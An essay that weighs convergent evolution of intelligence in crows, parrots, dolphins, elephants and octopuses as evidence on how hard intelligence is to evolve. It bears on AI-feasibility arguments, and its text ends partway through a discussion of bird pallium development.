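# Convergent Evolution of Intelligence in Birds, Cephalopods and Cetaceans as Evidence about How Hard Intelligence Is to Evolve

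## Why other animals can be evidence when our own evolution cannot

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Bats and birds both fly, though their last common ancestor had no wings. Intelligence seems to have evolved separately too. Crows, parrots and dolphins solve unfamiliar problems, plan, use tools or learn from one another at about the level of apes, and octopuses do at least some of this. None of these animals is our ancestor, and the last ancestors they shared with us were small animals with minimal brains.

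Astronomers who listen for radio signals from other civilizations want to estimate how often life on a planet leads to anyone capable of sending one. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how difficult intelligence is to produce at all, and evolution is the one process that has certainly produced human intelligence from scratch. Both groups naturally start from human evolution, but the bare fact that humans evolved is much weaker evidence than it looks, so evidence from other animals, such as crows and octopuses, is important.

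### The evolutionary argument for AI, and the trouble with it

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He pointed out that vertebrates and mollusks both include intelligent species, that birds use different brain regions for feats that mammals perform with the cerebral cortex, and that whales and elephants have very large brains and complex behavior. He took this as evidence that intelligence is easier to construct than people sometimes assume. He compared it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before any engineer managed it. The comparison relied on the general principle that if something has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult.

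In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument as premises, without including other animals. The first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do that, then humans can produce AI before long (Chalmers allows centuries). The conclusion is that AI will arrive unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The second premise rests on the idea that engineers ought to be faster because they have foresight, which evolution lacks. Chalmers listed several possible objections, including that evolution might have needed "an enormous amount of luck", but still thought the argument was plausible.

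Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took the possibility of luck more seriously. They noticed that the argument assumes, usually without its defenders saying so, that if evolution produced human intelligence, then human intelligence is not especially hard for evolution to produce. The argument needs this premise whether engineers design intelligence their own way or rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom set up two scenarios to test it.

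In *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence, a deliberately tiny fraction. Cosmologist Don Page's *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) estimates that the observable universe probably holds no more than 10^24 planets, so under Hard Intelligence a civilization should expect to be alone in its observable universe. But if the whole universe is large enough, such civilizations still exist somewhere.

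Suppose that you belong to one of them. You look into your planet's past and find that evolution produced your species. You would find the same under Non-hard Intelligence. Every evolved civilization finds that intelligence arose on its own planet, because planets where it failed to arise have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. It covers every necessary step along the human line, the sequence of ancestors leading to humans. The origin of life, complex cells and nervous systems could each have been extremely improbable, and we would still find all of them in our past.

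The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver (2007) described a related effect in *Paleontological Tests*. Any species that is extreme in some trait will have a history of that trait becoming extreme. Harry Jerison had charted the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size, for various groups over the past 200 million years. The chart shows a line climbing steadily towards humans, and some people took this as a sign that life in general tends to get smarter. Lineweaver replied that one could draw the same chart for nose length by tracing elephants back through their ancestors, because the noses get steadily shorter as one goes back.

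The elephant mistake comes from choosing a trait because humans excel at it. It differs slightly from the mistake Shulman and Bostrom identified, which arises because whoever chooses the trait must exist. Both can be avoided by looking at lineages other than our own. Page had argued that only evolutionary steps off our own ancestral line can be argued to be probable, so it would be interesting to see what complexity and intelligence developed on the way to, say, octopuses.

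### Why a second origin carries information

Shulman and Bostrom introduce their reply with echolocation, the use of reflected sound to find one's way, which humans did not need in order to evolve. Take two hypotheses. On one, echolocation exists on 100% of the planets that have observers broadly like us. On the other, it exists on 1% of them. Suppose that you start out evenly divided, and then you learn that Earth has bats and dolphins. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the "common" hypothesis as

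(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

The odds have moved from 1:1 to 100:1, because the observation was certain on one hypothesis and a one-in-a-hundred coincidence on the other.

The same calculation for human-level intelligence leaves the starting probability of 50% unchanged. The probability that a civilization finds human-level intelligence in its own planet's history is 1 under both Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence, so the result is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%. In the slides for a talk on the same subject, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman imagined a naive engineer who sees that Earth has both sonar and intelligence and judges the two to be about equally difficult. The engineer's conclusion about sonar is justified, because we would not expect to see sonar if it were very hard to evolve.

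Crows, parrots, dolphins and apes show *complex cognition*, meaning flexible problem-solving, planning, tool use or social learning. Our ancestors presumably had to pass through something similar before humans could exist to study the question, so we were bound to find that complex cognition arose at least once, in our own line, however unlikely that was. This selection effect does not guarantee that it arose in any other line. If the route from a simple nervous system to complex cognition depended on one-in-a-billion luck, we should expect no other line to have completed it. Finding complex cognition in lineages that split from ours before either had it is therefore much less surprising if the route is fairly easy.

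The elephant problem applies little, if at all, here. We ask about intelligence because we have a lot of it, but that is no reason to expect it in a crow.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that a person's confidence in Hard Intelligence is the sum of their confidence in each way it could be hard, so ruling out some of those ways lowers the total. In an invented example, someone gives Non-hard Intelligence 50% and divides the other 50% equally among three places where the extreme difficulty might lie: before the first nervous systems, between those and complex cognition, or between complex cognition and human-level intelligence. If evidence from other animals completely ruled out the second, 50 points would remain for Non-hard and about 33 for Hard, which rescale to 60% and 40%. That shift is real but hardly decisive, and its size depends almost entirely on how likely the second possibility seemed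 beforehand. Someone who had always thought the difficult part was getting from apes to humans should barely change their view. Shulman and Bostrom conclude only that convergence counts against great difficulty between primitive nervous systems and the brains of corvids (the crow family), elephants and dolphins. They allow that luck could still have been needed for whatever those lineages share or for the last stretch up to humans.

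Lineages off the human line can also be evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, since nothing guaranteed their failures either. The biologist Ernst Mayr made this case in the 1990s against the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had argued that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". If so, Mayr asked, why have bacteria, fungi and plants not become smart, and why has intelligence evolved in only one of more than two dozen animal phyla, or perhaps two counting the cephalopods? Sagan answered that bacteria and other single-celled organisms *did* evolve smartness, because they are our ancestors. This reply overlooks the selection effect by using our own lineage as evidence. Lineweaver pointed out that Mayr meant the microbes that split from our ancestors and have not evolved intelligence in the roughly three billion years since. Lineweaver also redrew Jerison's chart without the three other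 lineages that rise on it (birds, dolphins, and the hoofed and carnivorous mammals). All of the remaining increase in EQ was on the human line, and the other lineages stayed more or less flat after splitting from it.

I think it would be a mistake

 to read the flat lines as support for Hard Intelligence, however. Lineweaver was asking whether lineages in general tend to get smarter, and the chart suggests that they don't. Shulman and Bostrom were asking how often a whole planet succeeds, and a planet has a great many lineages. If each of a thousand lineages had an independent 0.3% chance of reaching complex cognition, nearly all of them would fail, and yet about 95% of planets would end up with at least one success.

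How much the animal evidence matters depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, your existence favors hypotheses on which many observers exist. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If you find yourself among the people created, you should give tails a probability of one half under SSA, but consider it a hundred times likelier than heads under SIA. Applied to evolution, SIA multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by something like 10^1000, because more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that even contrary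 evidence of a trillion trillion to one would make no difference against such a factor. Evidence from a few intelligent birds makes no difference either. (SIA does allow intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.) The animals therefore matter mainly to people who reason by SSA, under which the fact that humans evolved does not change the odds.

### Why great apes are weak evidence

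Chimpanzees are a poor second example of intelligence, as Stuart Armstrong (2014) explains in *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*. The test is whether intelligence can arise *independently*, and apes show at most that it can arise separately in closely related species. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas are close to ancestors that they share with us, and we would expect those ancestors to have been fairly intelligent, given that one branch of their descendants became human. Even a civilization that evolved only through extreme luck would probably have intelligent relatives, so finding them does little to separate Hard from Non-hard Intelligence. Jerison's chart fits this reading. The EQ of monkeys and apes stayed roughly the same after they split from the human line, so they seem to have inherited most of its rise from ancestors they share with us.

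Dolphins are a better case. Their last common ancestor with us was a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs, and if evolution after that point was reasonably independent, the dolphin lineage evolved its intelligence separately from ours. Armstrong then applies the argument a second time, using octopuses. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably less than a centimeter long and had the simplest of brains, if it had one at all. The octopus lineage got from there to octopus-level intelligence. If the small mammal was less intelligent than a modern octopus, the dolphin lineage then got from below octopus level to dolphin level. Neither lineage led to humans, and together they make the whole distance from tiny worm to dolphin look easy.

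The chaining is ingenious, but I would put less weight on it than on its two halves. It assumes that intelligence lies on something like a single scale, as Armstrong acknowledges. Octopuses may be poor at social intelligence, for instance, though Armstrong replies that one could rerun the argument with social insects. Also, no lineage ever took the combined route. Dolphins started from a mammal's brain, and how easily a mammal's brain can evolve to dolphin level implies little about what could evolve from an octopus's. Armstrong applied the argument to the Great Filter, which is whatever stops most planets from producing visible civilizations, and concluded that it probably does not lie between the worm and the dolphin. Armstrong guessed that it comes before the first central nervous systems.

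### When the lineages split

The argument works only if the ancestors we share with these animals lacked complex cognition. Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with octopuses to at least 560 million years ago, and a common round figure is 600 million. It was a small wormlike creature from which earthworms also descend.

Geologists still dispute that date. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, used molecular clocks, which use dated fossils to convert genetic differences between living species into time. They put the origin of Bilateria, the large group of animals with left and right sides, at about 578 to 568 million years ago. The branch that leads to both octopuses and humans came slightly later, between 574 and 553 million years ago. Such a clock needs an upper limit, a date by which the group had not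 yet evolved. Theirs came from the Weng'an fossils of China, which are about 587 million years old and include no definite bilaterians despite being very well preserved.

*Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) has since challenged that limit. It examines a similar set of fossils from Mongolia, preserved in much the same way but laid down between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. That set contains no definite animals either. If animals can be missing from rocks of that age, their absence from the Chinese rocks is weak evidence that they had not yet evolved. With older upper limits, the estimated age of Bilateria rises to between 667 and 692 million years, give or take 26 to 41 million. That would push the octopus split back by roughly a hundred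 million years. The case for convergence holds on either date, because nobody proposes that the ancestor was intelligent.

Birds are closer to us. The usual date for their last common ancestor with mammals is about 320 million years ago, though Lineweaver used 310 million and Shulman and Bostrom about 300 million. This date may be too recent as well. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (2025) describes clawed footprints from Victoria, Australia, that most probably belong to an early member of the reptile line. The tracks move the likely origin of the group containing reptiles, birds and mammals back by at least 35 to 40 million years.

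Our last common ancestor with whales and dolphins lived roughly 90 to 100 million years ago. *Evolutionary analyses of polymeric immunoglobulin receptor (pIgR) in the mammals*, a study of an immune-system gene, took a date of 94 million years from the TimeTree database, while Lineweaver used 85 million. Moravec had put the split at only 30 million years ago, which would have made dolphins much closer relatives of ours than they are. Some doubt remains, because paleontologists have found no definite fossils of placental mammals from before the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. But *A timescale for placental mammal diversification based on Bayesian modeling* notes that molecular clocks consistently place the group's origin before that extinction.

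These dates mark when the lineages split, not when intelligence appeared. When the ancestors of whales and humans diverged, both were unremarkable small mammals. Lineweaver gives their common ancestor an EQ of about 0.2, and the common ancestor of birds and humans an EQ below 0.1, on a scale where the average living mammal scores 1. These low EQs are stronger evidence of convergence than the age of the split, because an old split between two lineages that were already intelligent would not be evidence of convergence. Drawing on studies of fossil whales, Lineweaver places the rise in the dolphin group's EQ between about 60 and 20 million years ago, so it began some 30 million years after the whale and human lineages split.

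## Fossils and molecular clocks: when complex cognition arose in each lineage

Lineweaver's dates for the rise of dolphin brains span 40 million years and concern only one lineage. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, gathered dates for most of the animals commonly called intelligent. Animals have existed for more than 500 million years, but species that combine high general intelligence, social life and tool use appeared only in about the last 100 million, and mostly in the last 40 million. Mussini counts at least eight separate origins in that time: apes, Old World monkeys, New World monkeys, elephants, whales, crows, parrots and coleoids (octopuses, squids and cuttlefish).

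Recent dates for the origins of complex cognition support convergence, because they place those origins long after most of these lineages split. But eight origins close together in time might have a common cause, which would make them weaker evidence than eight independent origins.

### Dating an ability that leaves no fossils

Nerve tissue does not fossilize, so biologists reconstruct the history of the brain mostly by comparing living species, as *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* explains. Fossil skulls also provide evidence, because the braincase in birds and mammals fits closely enough to record the brain's size and rough shape. Sediment sometimes fills the braincase and hardens into a cast, called an endocast. Paleontologists can also make a digital endocast from a CT scan of the skull.

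An endocast is always bigger than the brain was, because membranes, blood vessels and fluid also occupy the braincase. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, measured the difference in living species. The brain filled 79% of the braincase in a beluga, but only about a third in two bowhead whales.

When researchers have no usable skull, living relatives are the next best guide. If the two oldest surviving branches of a group share an ability, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had it, and a molecular clock can then date that ancestor. But both branches might have acquired the ability later and independently, in which case it is younger than the ancestor and evolved twice rather than once. Researchers often combine fossils with comparisons of living relatives. *Dinosaur palaeoneurology* describes how they place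 digital endocasts on an evolutionary tree to estimate the brains of ancestors that nobody has found.

### The encephalization quotient and its weaknesses

Most of the dates for birds and mammals depend on EQ, the ratio of actual to expected brain mass.

To get the expected mass, researchers plot brain mass against body mass for some reference group, using logarithmic scales, and fit a line. For mammals as a whole, Waugh and Thewissen use a line equivalent to

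expected brain mass = 0.055 × (body mass)^0.75

with both masses in grams. The exponent is below 1 because brains grow more slowly than bodies. A mammal ten times as heavy as another should have a brain only about 5.6 times as heavy.

The whale *Dorudon atrox*, for example, lived about 39 million years ago. One skull has a braincase volume of 1,173 cubic centimeters, from which Waugh and Thewissen estimate a brain of 883 grams. They estimate the animal's weight, 1,023 kilograms, from the width of the bony knobs that join the skull to the spine. A typical mammal of that weight would have a brain of 0.055 × 1,023,000^0.75, or about 1,770 grams, so *Dorudon*'s EQ is 883 / 1,770, or about 0.50.

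That answer depends on the reference group and on the body weight, which is uncertain. Waugh and Thewissen think early whales are better compared with their closest land relatives, the even-toed hoofed mammals, in which brain weight scales with body weight to the power of 0.56. That relationship gives an expected brain weight of about 840 grams and raises the EQ of *Dorudon* from 0.50 to 1.05. An earlier study put the animal's body weight at 2,240 kilograms, which would lower the original EQ of 0.50 to about 0.28 for the same brain.

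Encephalization quotients (EQs) from different studies can be hard to compare. Lineweaver gives dolphins an EQ of about 8, level with humans, while Mussini gives them 4 to 5.

Even a perfectly measured EQ can mislead, because it can fall while the brain is growing if the body grows fast enough. *Genetic basis of brain size evolution in cetaceans* gives baleen whales (the filter feeders) a mean EQ of 0.21 and toothed whales 3.10. Yet the two bowheads, which are baleen whales, had brains of nearly three kilograms, about twice the size of a human's. EQ also ignores how tightly neurons are packed, and fossils don't preserve neuron counts. Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*, note that some crows and parrots have as many neurons as some primates with larger brains.

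Mussini defends the measure by arguing that relative brain size correlates with tool use, innovation, social complexity and problem-solving across very different groups. That seems enough to take a rise from 0.5 to 4 seriously, but it doesn't justify ranking a species at 1.0 above one at 0.8.

### Whales and other mammals

Whales descend from small hoofed mammals resembling *Indohyus*, which lived about 48 million years ago and had a small, simply folded neocortex. For the later stages, Mussini draws on *The evolutionary history of cetacean brain and body size* (Montgomery, Geisler and colleagues, 2013). The last common ancestor of whales and hippos, their closest living relatives, had an EQ of about 0.47, less than half the average for living mammals. The first fully aquatic whales had nearly the same EQ.

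EQ then rose twice, first to about 1.38 in the common ancestor of all living whales, about 35 million years ago. The second rise came 15 to 20 million years ago, at the origin of the group that includes dolphins, and eventually gave them higher EQs than any nonhuman primate. In some members of the group, relative brain size has grown faster over the past 10 million years than it did in the human line. Montgomery and colleagues note that until recently toothed whales, not primates, had the largest brains for their body size of any mammals.

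The first rise may be partly an artifact. Waugh and Thewissen noticed that researchers had estimated the weights of whales from before 34 million years ago mainly from their vertebrae or body length, and the weights of later whales from the skull. The apparent jump in EQ coincided exactly with this change in method. When they used the skull method throughout, the jump at 34 million years ago disappeared, and a significant rise appeared about 5 million years earlier, with the group that includes *Dorudon*. They had only seven specimens from before 34 million years ago, so this date could easily change again. They did not test the later rise in the dolphin group, which matters more here because dolphins supply most of the behavioral evidence.

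Shifting the date of cetacean brain enlargement by even 5 million years affects how plausible the proposed causes are. *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains* dates the first enlargement to about 32 million years ago and attributes it to cooling seas, where a heat-generating brain would be useful. If the brains grew well before the seas cooled, that explanation would be doubtful. *Brain size evolution in whales and dolphins* finds that large brains came before echolocation, which casts doubt on the idea that echolocation was the original cause. Relative brain size later rose separately in oceanic dolphins and in rorquals (a family of baleen whales), and fell in right whales and river dolphins. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, from 2025, keeps the older timing, placing the main changes 20 million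 years after whales became fully aquatic, and describes the cause as unresolved.

Elephants followed a similar timeline. Their early relative *Moeritherium* had an EQ of about 0.2 some 35 million years ago. EQ began a sustained rise about 30 million years ago, and by 8 million years ago the common ancestor of elephants and mammoths probably had an EQ about ten times that of *Moeritherium*.

Monkeys complicate the picture in Jerison's chart, in which monkeys and apes inherited most of their EQ from ancestors they share with humans. New World monkeys split from the Old World monkeys and apes more than 36 million years ago. Fossil endocasts suggest that both branches started with an EQ of about 1, similar to that of tarsiers, which are solitary and use no tools. Capuchins and spider monkeys later reached 3 to 4, as did most apes. Capuchins are therefore better evidence than chimpanzees that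 a high EQ can evolve independently of the human lineage, although they still started with a primate's brain and hands.

### Crows and parrots

The earliest birds did not have unusually large brains. Relative to body size, the brain of *Archaeopteryx*, which lived 150 million years ago, was within the range of other small dinosaurs, so flight did not require an unusually large brain.

Ksepka and colleagues traced later changes in relative brain size across more than 2,000 living birds, extinct birds and dinosaurs. They let the slope and height of the line relating brain size to body size differ between groups, rather than fitting one EQ line to all of them, and looked for the branches where either had changed. Nine of the changes fell between 66 and 56 million years ago, just after the extinction of the other dinosaurs. At first, relative brain size rose mainly because bodies shrank. Crows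 and parrots reached the largest relative brain sizes within roughly the last 23 million years.

Parrots and crows evolved large brains for their body size by different routes. The average parrot has about 17% of the body mass of the ancestral group in the analysis, whose other members include hawks and falcons, but 61% of the brain size. The ancestral scaling line would predict only about 40%. The crow family grew larger instead. Compared with the songbirds they evolved from, crows have bodies about 5.5 times as heavy and brains about 4.5 times as large, whereas a songbird that grew that much should only have tripled its brain size. Human ancestors also evolved larger bodies and brains together, and their brains grew more than expected.

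Evidence suggests that crows and parrots did not simply inherit a large brain from a common ancestor, even though parrots and songbirds are close relatives. The two groups reached large brains by different routes, and brain size relative to body size evolved about 13 times as fast in crows as in songbirds generally.

Dating the crow family's intelligence is harder than dating the family itself. Its oldest known fossils, *Miocorvus* and *Miocitta*, are about 15 million years old, which agrees with molecular estimates of the family's origin. But they are mostly fragments of limb bone, which can't be used to measure brain size. Mussini notes that these birds were small and may have been closer in cognition to ordinary songbirds than to most living crows. Fossils from the last 5 million years or so look modern. The 15-million-year date is therefore for the family's origin, and ravens may have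 become intelligent well after that.

For parrots, Mussini relies on living relatives. The kea of New Zealand belongs to one of the oldest surviving branches of the parrot family, and both keas and cockatoos solve puzzles and use tools. If both inherited these abilities from their common ancestor, it had them 30 to 40 million years ago. Fossils are too sparse to check this. The ancestor may also have been only moderately clever, and keas and cockatoos may have evolved greater intelligence separately, which would fit the later peak in brain size that Ksepka and colleagues report. Either way, the abilities are far younger than the split between birds and mammals.

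### The age of octopus intelligence

Octopuses could have been the exception. Lineweaver observed that after 600 million years of separate evolution, and despite their big brains, they "do not seem to be on the verge of building radio telescopes". That figure is the age of the lineage, not necessarily of its intelligence, but Mussini reads Lineweaver as implying that the intelligence is ancient too. If it were, octopuses would be serious evidence for Hard Intelligence, because their lineage would have reached complex cognition very early and then got no further for half a billion years.

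Mussini's reply begins with *Nautilus*, the living cephalopod that still has an external shell. Its brain is a ring around the esophagus with little internal division. Comparisons with other mollusks suggest that the first cephalopods, more than 480 million years ago, had a similar brain. If so, the elaborate brains of coleoids must have evolved later.

A popular hypothesis holds that coleoids became intelligent after losing their shells, which exposed them to predators but let them exploit more complicated habitats. If so, the timing depends on when they lost their shells. Fossils show that shells shrank or disappeared repeatedly over the past 360 million years, especially as fishes diversified in the age of the dinosaurs. This happened separately in the octopus lineage and in the lineage that includes squids and cuttlefish. Early members of both lineages apparently swam in open water, and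 the ancestors of *Octopus* and of cuttlefish probably moved to the shallow sea floor independently. If life on the sea floor favored intelligence, much of coleoid intelligence must be even more recent than the loss of shells.

The vampire squid provides separate evidence about when octopus brains became complex. Despite its name, it belongs to the earliest surviving branch of the octopus lineage. Brain scans show that its brain is fairly small and smooth, whereas several coastal octopuses have folded lobes. Mussini thinks the smoothness is more likely ancestral than a consequence of life in the deep sea, because squids and cuttlefish also have smooth brains. If so, the folding evolved within the octopuses, probably more than once. The common ancestor of coleoids would then have been more intelligent than other mollusks but much less intelligent than a modern octopus.

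The argument is plausible, but none of the fossils it relies on preserves a brain. Octopuses have no skull to leave an endocast, and Mussini's chart marks their EQ as not applicable. Paleontologists infer habitat from body shape, and then intelligence from habitat. The comparison with *Nautilus* and the vampire squid uses real brains, but it gives only the order in which features appeared, not their dates.

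In April 2026, Shin Ikegami and colleagues at Hokkaido University described fossil jaws of finned octopuses that lived 100 to 72 million years ago. They estimate that the animals were 7 to 19 meters long and crushed hard prey. The jaws are more worn on one side than the other, which the team interprets as a sign of handedness and so of advanced intelligence. In a Hokkaido University press release, their colleague Yasuhiro Iba links losing an external skeleton to becoming a large, intelligent predator, as the shell-loss hypothesis would suggest.

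Handedness is weak evidence of intelligence, since many animals with modest brains favor one side. If the interpretation is right, though, octopus intelligence goes back to the time of the dinosaurs, earlier than any date for crows or dolphins. It would still be less than a fifth as old as the cephalopod lineage.

A later date greatly weakens the octopus example. Lineweaver's dolphin example is stronger. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building telescopes, whereas the human line went from apelike ancestors to modern humans in less than 10 million. But the dolphin example is about the last step, from complex cognition to technology, and Lineweaver himself notes that an animal with no hands, living underwater, may be unable to build a telescope or may not want one.

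### Why the dates cluster

Among vertebrates, the absence of earlier intelligence seems to be real and not just a gap in the fossil record. Mussini looked for older candidates and found none convincing. Troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest relative brains outside the birds, had EQs similar to those of ostriches and chickens. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals from about 255 million years ago, had triple the EQ of its contemporaries outside the mammal line, but still only 0.52. Ichthyosaurs looked like dolphins but had reptilian brains. An intelligent soft-bodied species could more easily have gone unnoticed.

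One kind of explanation is that conditions changed in a way that allowed complex cognition to evolve. Large brains produce a lot of heat, so a cooler climate might have made overheating less of a problem. Mussini objects that parrots probably became intelligent in the tropics, before the main cooling he considers, which came at the end of the Oligocene about 23 million years ago. Primates and elephants also evolved large brains in warm regions, and octopuses are cold-blooded. Another candidate is the mass extinction 66 million years ago, but modern levels of relative brain size came tens of millions of years later. The only condition Mussini finds common to the lineages is a complex social or physical environment, and such environments are about as old as animals.

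The alternative explanation, which involves no trigger, is that relative brain size drifts at random in every lineage, with increases and decreases equally likely. Relative brain size cannot fall below zero but has no ceiling, so its range would widen and the highest value reached so far would keep rising, even if nothing favored large brains. More and more lineages would cross any given threshold.

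Simple drift is probably too slow, however. Mussini cites a 1983 curve by Dale Russell for the highest EQ among animals alive at each time:

ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − t) − 6.23

where t is the number of millions of years ago. On this curve the record doubles about every 51 million years. Random drift in a fixed number of lineages spreads out only in proportion to the square root of time, so its progress slows. Mussini's solution is that the number of species was also growing exponentially, and each new species was another trial. The mathematics can work. If lineages multiply exponentially and each one's EQ drifts by random percentages, the logarithm of the record rises in roughly a straight line, and so the record itself rises exponentially. Nothing unusual need have happened in the last 40 million years. Several lineages simply crossed a high threshold once there were enough lineages trying.

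Both inputs are open to dispute. Some paleontologists think that the number of species leveled off long ago and that much of the apparent growth comes from uneven sampling of the fossil record. Mussini relies on recent simulations that support continued growth. The recent points on Russell's curve include three species of *Homo*, and observer selection guarantees a rise along the human line. The curve's oldest points use living animals, such as the lamprey, in place of extinct ones.

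Pure drift also fits poorly with some of the detailed histories. Montgomery and colleagues found strong trends towards larger brains and bodies in whales, although decreases in EQ were common. Ksepka and colleagues think that selection for brain size itself took over in the birds with the largest brains. But relative brain size did not increase in every lineage. Some moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, returned to the relative brain size of non-avian dinosaurs as their bodies grew.

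A mixed account seems most likely, in which a growing number of lineages evolved in all directions and selection pushed a few of them much further. That would support Non-hard Intelligence over this stretch of evolution, because we could expect similar successes on any planet with enough animal lineages and enough time. A single trigger would support it less, since all eight origins might then depend on one lucky event. Mussini's survey makes a climatic trigger unlikely, but it cannot rule out a lucky inheritance, such as a way of building brains that these lineages shared before they split.

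## Brain development: how separately bird, whale and primate intelligence evolved

Crows, dolphins and apes all depend on the pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, for complex cognition. Every vertebrate has a pallium, so the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, a lizard-like animal, had one too. Its brain was small but could still have held a useful circuit. If crows and apes both inherited such a circuit and their lineages merely enlarged it, they would owe their intelligence to a lucky inheritance, which the fossil dates cannot rule out.

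To test this, biologists compare living animals by how the adult brain is wired, how the brain grows in the embryo, and which genes its cells use. For decades, the first two comparisons gave opposite answers about birds.

### Karten, Puelles and the dorsal ventricular ridge

The mammalian pallium consists mostly of neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. The bird pallium looks more like a set of unlayered lumps. Most of it is the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), which bulges into the fluid-filled space inside the forebrain. Early 20th-century neuroanatomists concluded from the missing layers that birds acted largely by reflex.

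Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how Harvey Karten, then a neuroanatomist at MIT, changed that view in the 1960s by mapping connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds. Karten found a circuit in the DVR much like the one in the neocortex. One group of neurons receives sensory signals from the thalamus (a relay station deeper in the brain), a second combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. In 1969 Karten argued that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor. If he was right, the neurons in the circuit are much older than mammals, and layers are just how mammals arrange them.

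A few decades later Luis Puelles, an anatomist at the University of Murcia, compared embryos and reached the opposite conclusion, that the neocortex and the DVR had evolved separately. The neocortex grows from the dorsal (upper) part of the embryonic pallium, whereas the DVR grows from the ventral (lower) part. In mammals, the ventral part mostly becomes the amygdala, which helps process emotion, and the piriform cortex, which processes smell.

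Karten and Puelles used different tests of common descent, and each can fail. Two lineages may evolve the same circuit separately because it works well. An inherited circuit may also survive while the way embryos build it changes. Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches and recorded which genes were active in individual cells.

### When and where the neurons form

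Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles), compared chicks, mice and geckos. They injected embryos with a chemical label that dividing cells build into their new DNA. Neurons that form around the time of the injection keep the label, so the team could later see where those neurons had settled and which part of the circuit they had joined. The team also examined a second sensory circuit that birds have in the hyperpallium, a region at the top of the forebrain.

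| | Mouse neocortex | Chick DVR | Chick hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives signals | Layer 4 | Entopallium (for vision) | Intercalated part |
| Combines signals | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Sends signals out | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |
| Embryonic origin | Dorsal pallium | Ventral pallium | Dorsal pallium |
| Order of formation | Output neurons first, combining neurons last | Receiving neurons first | No fixed order |

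Neither bird circuit forms in the mammalian order. This is more surprising in the hyperpallium, because it comes from the same embryonic region as the neocortex. In mice, when a neuron forms largely determines its function, but in the chick hyperpallium, neurons that form on the same day end up in all three parts of the circuit.

In geckos, the dorsal ventricular ridge formed in the same order as in chicks, but the dorsal cortex, a thin layered region above it, seemed to begin with output neurons, as the mouse neocortex does. A natural interpretation is that the common ancestor of all three already formed output neurons first in its upper pallium, and that birds later lost this order. If so, mammals inherited part of their developmental order. But the study had only eight gecko embryos, too few for statistical tests.

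Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons that had formed early in development. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, differed greatly between the species, but inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, did not. When software grouped the cells of both species by similarity, more than 85% of the cells came from a single species in four of the six excitatory groups, but in none of the four inhibitory groups.

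The paper concludes that the circuits probably evolved separately, but its methods cannot rule out inheritance from a common ancestor. That ancestor may have had the circuit, and natural selection may have preserved it while the way it develops gradually changed. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reply that the cerebellum, which amniotes certainly inherited, still forms in a tightly conserved order. They add that nobody has found the three-part circuit in amphibians, whose ancestors split off earlier. Both points favor convergence but don't settle the question, because the cerebellum is only one comparison and amphibians could have lost the circuit.

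Their computer simulation grew random networks on the mouse and chick schedules, and both produced similar spontaneous activity. The team takes this as a sign that similar demands shaped the two circuits, but it is weaker evidence because the connection strengths were set in the model rather than measured in animals.

### An atlas of the bird pallium

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024) is a draft of the second *Science* paper, which covers far more cells. The researchers recorded gene activity in about 92,000 cells from adult chickens and 142,000 from chick embryos at eight stages, then compared them with cells from mice, lizards and turtles.

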